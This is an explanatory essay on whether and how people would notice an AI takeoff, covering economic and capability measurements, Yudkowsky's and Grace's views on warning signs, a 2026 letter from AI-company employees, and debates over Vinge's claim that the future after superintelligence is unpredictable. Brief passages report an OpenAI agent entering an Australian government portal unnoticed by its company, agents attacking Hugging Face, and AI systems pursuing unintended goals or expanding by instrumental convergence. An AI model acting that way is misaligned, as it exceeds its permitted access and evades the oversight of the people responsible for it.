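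Theory does not settle which way interest rates should move. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argued that they would rise because people would compete to build up wealth before AI took over most work, since their share of the AI labour would depend on their wealth. Blockworks reports that, in a second paper, Maresca found that interest rates could fall to nearly zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had already objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

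The size of the market reaction is also puzzling. If 30 releases had each permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, yields would have been three percentage points lower by the end of 2025, but they were not. The falls must have faded, overlapped or been offset by other news. For now, interest rates are useful evidence that investors take AI seriously, but no one could confidently tell from a rise or fall in rates whether a singularity had become more likely.

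### The readings in 2026

American economic growth is still far below the 10% that people would notice at once, so any signs of a transformation would be in narrower measurements. Software is one place to look, because programmers took up AI early. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

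Companies' use of AI is rising steadily. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), cites Census Bureau survey data showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Companies report these figures themselves, and a manager may count a few chatbot subscriptions as using AI. The figures fit the early part of a J-curve, but they would also fit a technology less useful than its buyers had hoped.

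The labour market gives a more specific sign. In August 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. This gap is an early but narrow signal, like the losses that textile workers noticed in the 1780s.

Measurements of AI systems have changed much more than measurements of the economy. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score was 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by roughly 15 points a year without clearly accelerating again. The index therefore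 shows one change of pace, in 2024, rather than the continual acceleration that an intelligence explosion would produce. But the points are an artificial unit, so a steady rise could still have growing effects on the world.

METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, uses a more natural unit. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates put the recent doubling time nearer four months, which is still faster than before. Hyperbolic growth would show up as shrinking doubling times like these, although a single drop could also be a one-off improvement.

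METR's time-horizon test is reaching its limit. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. If horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow from 16 hours to 128 in a year, and METR could not distinguish the two with its current tasks. AI progress could therefore accelerate from this point without the best-known measure of it showing the change.

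Epoch and METR are independent of the companies whose models they test, but figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It later reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work by August, a figure that depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Yet Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

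The last two findings can both be true. Suppose a research project consists of steps that researchers must complete one after another, and AI does 26% of the work instantly. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the project finishes only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to halve the total time, either by doing more of the work or by helping people do the rest faster. The share of research that AI leads could therefore rise a long way before research sped up much, but each further increase would then have a larger effect. At a share of 90%, under the same assumptions, the project would finish ten times as fast.

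## Who would notice first

A takeoff could transform one person's working week while leaving their neighbour's unchanged. Whether people in general would notice depends on whose lives changed first and whether others believed those people's accounts.

In a 1998 comment on Vernor Vinge's singularity, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected most of humanity to take no part. A small group might pass "beyond view", he wrote, and everyone else "will barely be aware anyway".

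His reason was that a "resistive term" is enough to make any singularity finite. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so breakdowns and power failures would hold the group back. The mathematics is sound. A quantity that grows as dX/dt = X² reaches infinity at a finite date, but one that starts at 1 and grows as dX/dt = X² − X³/1,000 levels off at 1,000. But a thousandfold rise would still be hard to overlook, so resistance doesn't necessarily keep a change small.

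Benford also thought the group would have to defend its supplies against an envious and outraged humanity. This conflicts with the rest of his comment, because people can't be outraged by something they have barely noticed. Everyone else might find out through competition for supplies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that if one advanced chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the recent price. Anyone who rented chips for other purposes would notice the increase, even if they never used the AI.

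### A parallel world

In late 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that by the following summer many people who worked with the most advanced AI would feel they lived in "a parallel world" to people who didn't.

He was at home with a newborn baby and noticed how little AI he saw. There were no drones or self-driving cars in his town, and social media looked much the same as always. Then, while his family slept, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a simulation of predators and their prey. It took about five minutes, whereas a similar program had taken him several weeks a decade earlier. He spent hours adding to it, until the baby woke up.

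Clark thought that noticing AI progress took curiosity, access to a good system, the skill to turn curiosity into tasks, and free time. Few people have all four. Hundreds of millions were already using ChatGPT, but by his account most people asked AI things like how to keep a turkey moist.

This explanation doesn't depend on secrecy, since anyone could pay for the tool that impressed him. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes a similar gap in public debate. Much of the discussion of AI in 2025 was about whether progress was slowing, while the time horizon of the best model METR had tested rose fourfold, to nearly three hours. METR published those measurements, so people who missed the change mostly hadn't been following them. The first people to notice a takeoff might therefore be heavy users, whether or not they work for an AI company.

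The feeling Clark described is weak evidence that anything historic is happening. He compared the AI economy to cryptocurrency, which had also moved oddly fast relative to everything around it. People in a fast-moving field can feel cut off from the rest of the world whether or not their field ever changes it. But Clark argued that AI already touched much more of the ordinary economy than cryptocurrency did.

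### Smoke without an alarm

People who see a change early may also keep quiet about it. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign of approaching AGI would make everyone agree that it was time to act.

He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. When students were alone, 75% of them responded to the smoke. When they sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. When three real students sat together, only three groups out of eight reported the smoke, although it became thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups.

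Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened. Each person stays outwardly calm while glancing at the others, and takes their calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. People respond to alarms even though, as he points out, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door.

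He thinks AI would give plenty of warning signs, but people could always explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. Someone could say that each later achievement didn't need much general intelligence either.

His historical examples are people who should have been the first to know. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but three years later he oversaw the first one. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from headlines about Hiroshima.

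These are failures of prediction, whereas the students in the experiment failed to respond to something already in the room. Wright was wrong about when he would fly, but he would almost certainly have noticed when he did. Fermi had changed his mind at least three months before his reactor ran, because by then he could see how to build it. Yudkowsky mentions a better example of people missing a change that had already happened. The Wrights knew they had flown, but four years after their first flight some respected thinkers were still saying that heavier-than-air flight was impossible.

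Yudkowsky also chose remarks that had turned out to be wrong, so they don't show how often experts misjudge the timing. Fermi's estimate wasn't clearly a mistake, since it left a one-in-ten chance of a chain reaction, which was reason enough to prepare for one.

The essay explains why even AI researchers might be slow to notice. Most judge progress by what they know themselves, but the timing of a breakthrough depends on the most advanced project. Even people on that project may not find their work getting easier, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard. Researchers who judge by how hard their work feels could therefore feel as far from AGI one year before it arrives as they did ten years before.

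AI researchers' forecasts showed little sign of a firm basis. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them and asked some when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance within 121 years. Others answered nearly the same question about every *task*, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 44 years.

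### How concern spreads

Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, thinks Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms, including real ones. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The participant surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. She thinks alarms mostly help in simpler ways, such as waking people up or giving them a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement.

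In her account, concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else smells something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. She thinks people came to take several real dangers seriously this way. A few scientists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Others disagreed with them until the end, but the argument led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. Small groups were also investigating damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence for it in 1976, after which several countries banned the chemicals responsible.

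Yudkowsky could accept all this and reply that the lack of alarms is the problem. Grace admits that the gradual process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI. The process also takes time, and if AI research sped up as quickly as Chan and colleagues think it could, people might still be asking each other whether there was any danger.

The two also differ over what the students in the experiment were thinking. If Yudkowsky is right, they suspected a fire but were afraid of looking foolish. But those who stayed told the researchers afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the others in the room.

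The participants' accounts may not be reliable, since the presence of others clearly did affect them. Darley and Latané favoured the view that being around calm people changes how someone interprets what they see. If so, people surrounded by others who treat AI as ordinary might fail to recognise a takeoff, which is worse than recognising it and keeping quiet.

Grace also points out that the group could sometimes be right, because several people together have more evidence than one person does. Embarrassment also doesn't always make people less careful. In her informal Twitter poll, a fair number of people said they felt pressure to take precautions more often than pressure not to.

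She adds that each person who walks out makes it easier for the next to follow. In a standard example from sociology, 100 people are in a building. The first will leave whatever happens, the second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on, so everyone ends up outside. If only the second person changes, and now waits until two people have gone, the first leaves and the other 99 stay. The second crowd looks calm and the first terrified, although they are almost equally worried. We can therefore infer little from a calm public about how many people have privately noticed something.

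### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that their companies believed AI research could be close to being automated, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

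The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, nevertheless thought the letter showed unmistakably that many people in the laboratories expected automated research to accelerate soon and were terrified of what might follow. The letter is good evidence of what the signatories expected, but weaker evidence that a takeoff had already begun, because they were writing about what might happen next.

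This looks more like Grace's account than Yudkowsky's. No single event had convinced everyone, yet more than a thousand people from rival companies put their names to the same worry, and others then joined them. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's head Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Anyone thinking of signing could see that some very senior people already had, which must have made it less embarrassing.

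Yudkowsky had instead imagined that in the last years before AGI, the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles that mocked fears of extinction. He said he had made up parts of this picture only to be concrete, so it would be unfair to treat it as a firm forecast.

He was more accurate about how people would argue. He imagined sceptics in those years pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. By 2026 AI systems could do both to some extent, and people were arguing instead about whether the papers were any good. He expected warning signs to look like this, but people would also argue this way if the papers really were bad.

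His theory also explains little about what kept the companies from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among AI's builders that progress might soon have to slow, but no laboratory thought it could slow down alone without falling behind. A student who walks out of a smoky room risks a little embarrassment, while a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals who keep building the thing it was worried about. All the companies could see the danger, and know that the others saw it too, without any of them slowing down. The fact that the laboratories haven't stopped therefore doesn't show that they have noticed nothing alarming.

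Governments can act without this kind of agreement. Fortune reports that, before the letter came out, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. The officials had much the same effect as the person in the vest, because the companies had to comply whether or not they were worried.

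### How far to trust insiders

People inside AI companies do have better information. Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that OpenAI had used an internal version of Astra, which the public could not yet use, to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. These companies also measure how much research AI is doing, and insiders see the results before anyone decides whether to publish them.

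The signatories had conflicting financial interests. An employee who owns shares benefits if investors believe the company is about to automate research, but could lose money if governments then slow the company down. Rules that slowed every company might also protect the ones in the lead. The letter is still probably more trustworthy than a product launch, because the signatories were asking for something that could cost them money.

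Selection may be a bigger problem. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and the most worried of them are more likely to sign a letter. The number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues read the letter and disagreed. And if the signatories would have signed the same text in 2023, their signatures in 2026 aren't evidence that anything changed in between.

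A researcher's change of mind would be more informative. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking AI researchers in advance what would count as their personal fire alarm, or what they were confident AI would not do within a given number of years. Anyone could later compare their answers with what happened. This would reduce the selection problem because it compares researchers with their own earlier views instead of with the public.

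Yudkowsky had tried something similar at a conference where several famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One doubted that AI would reach 80 or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The best systems then scored between 50 and 60%. Within months, one system had reached about 70%, which made the prediction look much less safe, though it had not failed.

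Outsiders can also test what insiders say. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results as conference submissions. The AI managed the engineering, but it settled on a few ideas too early and had trouble giving them up. The human authors rejected both of the AI's papers, one of them strongly. Two papers are a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that AI was about to do AI research on its own. Clark, who had signed the letter, described this study in the same issue and said the singularity might be delayed.

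Insiders can also miss what their own systems are doing. Clark had predicted that the new AI economy would feel "somewhat ghostly, even to practitioners", because so much of it would be machines dealing with other machines. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, and the company did not learn of it until August. A takeoff would leave far more traces than a single intrusion. But as agents take over more of the research, the people running the laboratories will depend more on logs and summaries to know what is happening there. They might still be the first to notice a takeoff, but weeks or months after it began.

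## The argument that the future after superintelligence cannot be predicted

Someone who noticed a takeoff on its first day might still have no idea where it was going. Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could know where it was going, which is called the event-horizon claim.

Vinge came to the claim through a problem with his own fiction. One of his early stories, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee that becomes far smarter through a link to a computer. The important sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and John Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge could imagine extending the technology to a human, but he couldn't imagine what that person would think.

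By 1993 Vinge believed that other writers who tried to extrapolate carefully also felt "an opaque wall across the future" (Vinge 1993). They could once set unknowable beings millions of years away, among galactic empires, but now even a story about an empire of nearby planets seemed to lie beyond what they could predict. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview from the same decade, he said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

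Vinge thought we would be no more able to understand the world after superintelligence than a goldfish is to understand ours. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, he said, somebody could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. A mailing-list post from the late 1990s, *Re: The Singularity*, draws the same distinction. It says that people in 1798 couldn't predict how 1898 would turn out, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998, but Vinge worried that people might be unable even to imagine the possibilities.

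He never set the argument out in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Once minds much smarter than ours exist, the future will depend on their decisions.
2. Nobody can predict a mind's decisions without being at least as intelligent as it is.
3. Therefore people today cannot predict the future beyond that point.

Campbell's letter supports this argument less than it seems to. A novelist has to write down what a superhuman character says and plans, which takes cleverness the novelist may not have. A forecaster needs much less cleverness. He could say that a superhuman investor would probably get rich, even if he couldn't name one share it would buy.

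*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the discussion continued on a mailing list for two weeks. Two of the critics doubted the first premise. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything; Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria can each be considered the dominant species on Earth, Nielsen wrote, and superhuman machines might similarly occupy a niche that people don't. The philosopher Max More expected a superintelligence to need money, experiments and people's cooperation, and therefore to move mostly at the pace of slower organisations.

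Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He wrote that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though he feared that some second-rate ones would remain on Earth with us. But the first premise doesn't require superhuman minds to want to rule. Orangutans depend heavily on the decisions of people who have never thought about ruling them. More's point is stronger, but it mainly affects how soon the future would depend on the new minds. Most of the dispute is over the second premise.

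### What we shall only know tomorrow

Karl Popper argued that the future can't be predicted long before superintelligence became a common worry. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized people, Marxists among them, who claimed to have found the laws of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because we can't know today what we will only find out tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

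Popper meant his argument to cover machines too. He argued that neither a scientist nor a calculating machine could predict its own future results, because once it had worked them out, they would no longer be in the future.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

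Vinge's second premise works much like Popper's argument, since a person who could name a smarter mind's decision in advance would already have worked it out. But Popper's argument implies that we only have to wait to learn what we can't predict, while Vinge's implies that waiting would help only if we also became more intelligent.

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments don't depend on superintelligence, so they applied just as well in 1800. If they ruled out all prediction, nobody could ever have forecast anything, and neither man believed that. Popper said explicitly that an economist could still predict what would happen under certain conditions. MacIntyre thought much of life was predictable because of timetables, the laws of nature and statistical regularities, such as people catching more colds in winter.

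The argument rules out only predictions of a discovery's content. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that people would find easier ways to move heavy loads. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. He was roughly right, although he could not have described all the techniques engineers would use. Vinge himself made such a forecast when he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

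People can sometimes predict even the content of a discovery. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described gallium, including its approximate density, four years before anyone found it. He could do this because chemists already had the concept of an element and his table of elements had a gap. MacIntyre's argument covers only discoveries that need a radically new concept, and we don't know how much of the future depends on those.

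Faster research would make Popper's problem worse, though. Suppose AI did a decade's worth of research every year, a possibility Sam Altman has raised. A ten-year forecast would then have to allow for as many unknown discoveries as a hundred-year forecast does at the old pace. Forecasters could predict fewer years ahead, even if people could understand every discovery.

### Whether people are like goldfish

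Hanson also wrote one of the thirteen comments, in which he objected to the idea that intelligence is a ladder on which each creature is baffled by anything much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything in the abstract, not because we are so far above them.

Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a huge range of ideas. Humans became general when they acquired language. Even a rather stupid computer program, if it is general, can take in nearly anything explained in enough detail. New kinds of mind might require new concepts, but Hanson saw no reason why people couldn't learn them, since they had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought.

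Hanson accepted that one person can hold only so much in mind. But groups already understand things that none of their members do, and manage systems too complex for any one person. He therefore saw no abrupt limit to how far ahead we can see. He wrote that our view of the future "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though he allowed that new kinds of mind might make the future harder to predict.

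The July 1998 post *Incomprehensible Minds* adds that the sciences of mind let us imagine "a zoo of possible minds". We can ask when people could build each kind, who would want it, and which kinds competition would favour. Anyone who thinks superhuman minds are incomprehensible has to believe that all this work would miss the concepts that matter most.

Another critic, Damien Sullivan, went further. He thought a greater mind would differ from ours only in speed and memory, as a newer chip differs from an older one, because a person can follow any procedure that a computer can.

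Vinge had already questioned this sort of argument in 1993. He called a human-like mind that only ran faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that it was the important case. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed", he wrote, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If a mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a dog's, extra time and patience would not give us its insights.

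Vinge and Hanson disagree about whether such a step exists. Hanson has the better evidence, because the theory of computation gives a reason to think that a system that is already general cannot reach a higher kind of generality, while Vinge has only an analogy. But the theory ignores limits on time and memory. A person who needed ten thousand years to follow a plan could understand it in principle but, like the goldfish, would never understand it in practice.

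The mathematics of 2026 gives some support to both Hanson and Vinge. Mathematicians began to understand the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days of its release, as Hanson would expect. But the physicists who accepted OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory without fully understanding it are a little closer to the goldfish in Vinge's analogy.

In both cases, however, the understanding came after the proof. Hanson's reply is about whether people could follow a superhuman mind's reasoning once they had seen it, not whether they could predict it. Twain might have understood antibiotics in an afternoon if someone had explained them, but in 1890 he couldn't have predicted which mould would produce one.

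The programmer Hal Finney suggested that people might get a few simple facts about superhuman minds right, as long as the facts were on a level they could grasp. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the mailing list, he took up the comparison between people and insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world that includes people. A butterfly avoids large animals, and it is right to, since some people try to catch butterflies. Fleas, lice and cockroaches have lived off people very successfully without knowing anything about human society.

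This is a good reply to the claim that we could know nothing at all, but natural selection had millions of years to fit insects to living among large animals, and we would have had no such preparation for superintelligence. An insect's model also fails when people do something new. A butterfly's instincts don't warn it that a meadow is about to become a car park, and a forecaster would most want to know about such events.

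### A stronger chess player

Another answer to Vinge accepts that we can't predict a smarter agent's moves but holds that we can still be fairly sure of the result it will reach. This idea is called Vingean uncertainty after him, although anyone who accepts it has to reject his claim that everything after superintelligence is unknowable.

The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. The people who built it were not that good at chess, so they could not always have known its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this reasoning to any field too complicated for perfect play. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, because anyone can learn to play that game perfectly, and a superhuman player could do no better.

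Chess ratings show how much a person can know about the result anyway. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If your opponent's rating is *d* points above yours, the share of the points you should expect is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Your expected score, *E*, is 1/11, or about 9%, against someone rated 400 points higher, and about 1% against someone rated 800 points higher. As the gap widens, you can be more certain that your opponent will win, but their next move generally becomes harder to predict.

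If you had a 90% chance of predicting each of your opponent's moves in a forty-move game, you would predict all forty correctly only about 1.5% of the time, but you could still be 99% sure who would win.

Someone can know a lot about how a chess game will end but little about the moves that will lead there. Suppose that before each move by the chess computer Deep Blue, you write down a probability for every legal move. Now imagine another player who picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect their games to end very differently.

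| | Deep Blue | The random player |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | The probabilities you wrote down | The same probabilities |
| A move you thought unlikely | It probably saw something you missed | It has probably blundered |
| End of the game | It almost certainly wins | A competent player should beat it |

Suppose a game has ten turning points, each with a good move and a losing move that you can't tell apart, so you give each move a 50% chance. Deep Blue can tell them apart, so it picks the good one every time and survives all ten. A player who chooses at random survives all ten about once in a thousand games. Your forecast of each move is equally vague for both players, but you can still predict that Deep Blue will do better because you know it chooses its moves to win.

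A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one per second would need more than six years to repeat one second of its work. The prediction would be correct but would arrive long after the game was over. Popper said much the same of machines that try to predict their own results.

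The objection does show that Vinge's second premise is too strong. To predict a decision exactly, a person needs the procedure behind it and enough computing power to run it in time, and a slow mind with a fast enough machine might have both. The bigger weakness is that the premise is only about decisions, while the conclusion is about the future as a whole. In chess, the result can be easy to predict even when the individual moves are hard to predict.

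### What Bostrom thought we could still predict

Nick Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that unpredictability, taken literally, is a very strong claim, because it means nobody could know much about the world after a singularity, however hard they tried. He thought superintelligence might well arrive suddenly, but was not at all sure it would make the future unpredictable.

He expected a superintelligence to start spreading into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought there might not be several independent minds in competition, but if there were, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. Economists similarly predict that when many people compete to sell something, its price tends to fall towards the cost of production, no matter who the sellers are or how clever their plans are.

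Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that values might determine the outcome. People will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those minds want. The minds could then use advanced technology to shape the world as they wished. If only a few sets of values are plausible, the future has only a few "tracks", each ending in a world with as much as possible of whatever the mind in control values. A forecaster would need to work out which values the most influential people held when they built the first superintelligence.

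He acknowledged that even if we knew the future would contain as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out how anyone would arrange matter to produce it, or to imagine what the pleasure would feel like. He agreed that posthumans could in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but denied that this would stop us from usefully predicting much of what they did.

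Nielsen's replies do not depend on what the new minds would want. He first objected to how people were using the word "unpredictable". A future is completely unpredictable only if we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but it was useful to know that Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole.

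Nielsen then suggested working out what even a superintelligence could not do. If Einstein was right, it almost certainly couldn't send a message faster than light. It also couldn't build a device that copies unknown quantum states. Two groups of researchers noticed that second limit in 1982 and proved it from facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. It may be possible to derive other limits from what we already know. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about the politics or economics of such a world, but he pointed out that people are poor at forecasting these even today.

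### When nobody knows the goal

Deep Blue is a very favourable case for prediction because its builders chose its goal, the rules of chess never changed, and people could judge its strength from past games. We might have none of these advantages with a superintelligence.

Suppose you play an opponent rated 400 points above you, and you think they are equally likely to be trying to win or to lose. If they are trying to win, you should expect to score 9%. If they are trying to lose, you will score nearly 100%. Your overall expected score is about 55%, much the same as against a player of your own strength. You can be confident that your opponent will get the result they want because they are so strong, but you can't infer from their strength which result that is.

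Bostrom's tracks have the same weakness. He argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He could imagine one that wanted only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he could not see why anybody would build it. Companies now train AI systems on large amounts of data, and the systems do not always behave as intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running on OpenAI's models, but nobody could have predicted the attack from the values of the people who worked at OpenAI. If the people who build a superintelligence make a serious mistake, their intentions may be of little use in predicting what it will do.

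A forecaster who doesn't know a superintelligence's goal can still look for steps that many different goals would require. Researchers call this overlap instrumental convergence. If explorers found a huge alien machine, they might recognise its pipes and superconducting cables and work out that it was moving energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Nearly any large project needs energy and materials, and this is the best reason to expect a mind whose aims we don't know to expand into space.

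So far, astronomy provides the only test of that forecast, and the result is ambiguous. Astronomers have seen no sign of another civilisation expanding through space. There may be no other civilisations, which would leave the forecast untouched, or others may have produced superintelligences that didn't spread in any way we can recognise. Vinge thought the singularity might explain the lack of signs, since civilisations that had gone through it would be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, and nobody has the evidence to decide between them.

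Competition between several superintelligences poses a different problem for prediction, because intelligence makes the result predictable only when one side has much more of it than the other. A strong chess player will probably beat a weak one, but two equally strong players should each expect half the points, whether they are beginners or far better than any human.

Some games also reward players for being hard to predict. In rock, paper, scissors, the safest strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal chances, and even a more intelligent player can't do better against an opponent who does the same. MacIntyre thought this helps make human affairs unpredictable, because people in conflict try to hide their own plans while guessing other people's. A forecaster could still predict that each player will win about a third of the rounds in a long match. But that average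 is little help when a single round matters, as in a war that happens only once.

The number of possible outcomes also grows quickly once several minds share control. Suppose there are five plausible sets of values. If one mind with one of these sets controls everything, there are five possible tracks under Bostrom's argument. If ten equally powerful minds share control, each with one of these sets, there are 1,001 possible combinations, even if we count only how many minds hold each set. Each combination could lead to different outcomes, depending on which minds bargained, fought or changed sides.

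Knowing everyone's goals might not be enough to predict what happens either. In his replies, Vinge imagined two countries with secret programmes to build a military superintelligence, both convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Each spies on the other with ever better technology, until the race comes down to a few hours in which both take enormous risks. We know what both governments want in this story, but Vinge thought it might end in human extinction, which neither of them wants.

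Physical limits are a safer basis for prediction because they apply to every goal and any number of agents, but they leave out most of what people care about. We can use the speed of light to work out the minimum time a message from another star would take to reach Earth, but not whether anyone here will be alive to read it. In his answer to Gregory Benford, Vinge also fairly warned that some of what we regard as immutable barriers "may simply be misconceptions on our part". Even so, a well-tested law of physics is a much better guide than a guess about what a superintelligence would want.

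### What Vinge conceded

Vinge noticed that his critics in 1998 most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's.

Vinge fell back on what he called a mild form of the claim, that technology and progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from those of the past and less knowable. Hanson had argued that any mind with a human level of thought could understand higher levels in a general way, and Vinge answered that he had no "killer argument" against this. He wrote that his intuition still favoured the strong version, but that he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

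He could now picture a superhuman mind whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's but rested on a vast amount of unconscious work, much as our own awareness seems to be a small part of what goes on in our heads. From outside, it might look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. If he was right, people might understand such a mind's goals and even discuss them with it, but be unable to follow how it reached its conclusions, much like someone watching Deep Blue play chess.

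Hanson said he was now mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though he wondered why Vinge still liked the word. He thought the real disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants' world in a billion years may be very hard for us to imagine, but Vinge expected such a world within a few decades, and Hanson wanted an argument for that speed. A little later he gave up, complaining on the mailing list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we got superhumans.

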